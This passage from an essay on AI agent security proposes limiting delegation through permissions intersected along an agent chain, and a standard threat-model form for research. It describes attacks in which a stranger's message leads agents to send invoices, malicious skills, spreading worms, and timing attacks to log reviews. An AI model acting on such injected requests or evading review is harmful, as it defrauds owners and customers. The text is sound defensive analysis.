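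Limiting delegation is an alternative that doesn't require knowing how a text influenced the model. Each agent would have a list of permitted actions, and a request could use only the permissions that every agent in the chain holds. For example:

support = {look up orders}

private = {look up orders, read invoices, send invoices}

bookkeeping = {read invoices, send invoices}

support ∩ private ∩ bookkeeping = ∅

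No action is on all three lists, so the software would block the sending of the invoices however persuasive the stranger's message was. The owner could still have them sent by asking the private agent directly, because a chain that starts with that agent includes permission to send invoices.

The protection depends on how broad each permission is. If customers often ask for copies of lost invoices, the owner will want to let the support agent send them, so "send invoices" will be on all three lists and the stranger's request will go through. A permission to send an invoice only to the customer named on it would block the stranger and still serve real customers. Writing permissions this precisely takes work, and an owner who asks an agent to "sort out the accounts" may not know in advance which permissions the agent will need.

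Software must also track which chain a request belongs to. If the private agent saves the stranger's request and acts on it during a scheduled run the next morning, the chain may appear to start with the private agent, which is allowed to send invoices. Limits on delegation therefore need some record of origin, at least for saved text.

*GAP* (2026) proposes a common way to manage such permissions. It is an individual draft that the IETF, which sets internet standards, has not adopted as a standard. Under it, an operator grants permission under stated conditions, software checks each action against a current grant, and every decision leaves a permanent record. The record would help an investigator reconstruct what happened to the invoices. But a valid grant shows only that the operator allowed an action, not whose words led the agent to attempt it.

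For now, limits on delegation look more practical than tracking the origin of every instruction. A company can enforce these limits on its own agents with ordinary software, and they are useful even if they cover only a few dangerous actions, such as payments and messages to new addresses. Tracking origins across organisations would require wide adoption and a better solution to the labelling problem.

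### What a standard would add

Jha and colleagues reviewed 142 studies on the security of AI coding tools and found limited agreement on terms, threat assumptions and evaluation. New surveys often sort the same attacks in a new way. For example, a malicious skill belongs to the first of five stages in Deng and colleagues' scheme, mostly to the second of three layers in Wang and colleagues', and to the last of four layers in Xu and Chen's.

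These differences would matter less if every study recorded where the attacker started, what the agent could do and what counted as success. Readers could then translate a result from one scheme to another. A standard threat model could therefore be a short form that researchers fill in, without all having to adopt the same taxonomy.

The form could have a small core for every study and extensions for particular topics.

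| Part | Fields |
| --- | --- |
| Core | Asset, attacker's position or "no attacker", attacker's knowledge and goal, agent's permissions, trust boundaries, success criterion, exclusions, software version and settings |
| Plugin extension | Contents, stage, changes after review |
| Automation extension | Trigger, frequency, authority used, confirmation, persistence, time to notice |
| Spread extension | Contacts, channel, definition of a compromised agent, persistence, changes in wording, hops, need for an outside attacker |

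Each part would have a version number, so readers would know which results they could compare directly. For example, a study of a worm might use version 1 of the core and version 2 of the spread extension.

### Objections to a standard

One objection to a shared threat model is that agents differ too much. In its request for information, NIST acknowledges that not every threat applies to every agent and asks how threats vary with the model, tools, hosting and use. The products described here also differ. OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default, while Snowflake's agent pauses when it needs permission. Nous Research prevents scheduled runs of its Hermes agent from creating more scheduled jobs.

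This is a good argument against requiring every product to defend against the same attacker, but not against asking the same questions about each one. For example, "Does a person confirm the action?" makes sense for all three products, though the answers differ. A developer whose agent never contacts other agents could leave out the spread extension and say why. Agents that control machinery or medical devices are harder cases, because physical injury may matter more than stolen data. They would need their own extensions, written by people who know those fields.

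Another objection is that agents change faster than standards. OpenClaw's scheduler is one example. In April 2026, OpenClaw read its periodic tasks from HEARTBEAT.md every 30 or 60 minutes, depending on how the owner logged in to the model provider, and by default didn't send the results to anyone. The community guide *Automation & Integrations* says the scheduler was renamed in version 2026.8.1. By late November, OpenClaw had replaced the heartbeat with ordinary jobs that report to the owner, so a standard that named the heartbeat would already be out of date.

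Fields such as "trigger" and "time to notice" would have stayed useful through all these changes, although the answers would have changed. In April an owner with default settings might have had to look for the results of a periodic check, whereas in November the results would have arrived as a message. Recording the software version lets a reader see why two studies disagree. These measures work less well for new kinds of risk, because a standard can't have a field for something nobody has thought of. A later version of the standard can add one, but older studies will still lack the information.

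A risk list such as OWASP's may be enough for a small business choosing its first agent. It is quick to read and covers problems the owner might never have considered, and few small businesses could test an agent themselves. A researcher comparing two defences needs more detail, because a single entry on the list can cover several kinds of attacker. People can use the list to choose which threats to examine and the form to record how they tested each one.

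The hardest objection to answer is that a fixed form encourages box-ticking. A company could write "daily human review" under "time to notice" even if the reviewer sees only a message that all jobs succeeded. It could also choose an attacker that its product already stops, fill in every field truthfully and advertise the result. Xu and Chen warn that focusing on protections against hostile input can create a false sense of security, and a completed form could do the same.

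Requiring each entry to state whether somebody measured it, assumed it or never tested it could prevent some of this. Under that rule, Zhang and colleagues would mark their success rates as measured and their five contacts per agent as assumed. The company with the daily review would have to report how often reviewers noticed a planted attack, or state that it hadn't checked. Standardising the fields but not the attacks would also make it harder to design a product that passes only a known test. A company could still choose an unrealistic attacker, so customers, auditors or independent researchers would have to examine that choice.

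A completed form could also help attackers. In its request, NIST asks which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities if made public. The time of a log review is one example, because an attacker who knew that the owner reviews the logs at 8:00 could begin at 8:05. Developers could publish the entries that apply to every copy of a product, such as its default permissions and shortest run interval, while owners kept their own schedules and contact lists private. Publishing the defaults of an open-source platform would reveal little, because attackers can already read them.

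The practical case is therefore strongest for a small standard. Researchers who already know how they set up their experiment could fill in the core quickly, and readers would not have to guess at the setup. A mandatory list of attackers and defences would be much riskier because it could become outdated within months and would give companies a fixed target to satisfy.
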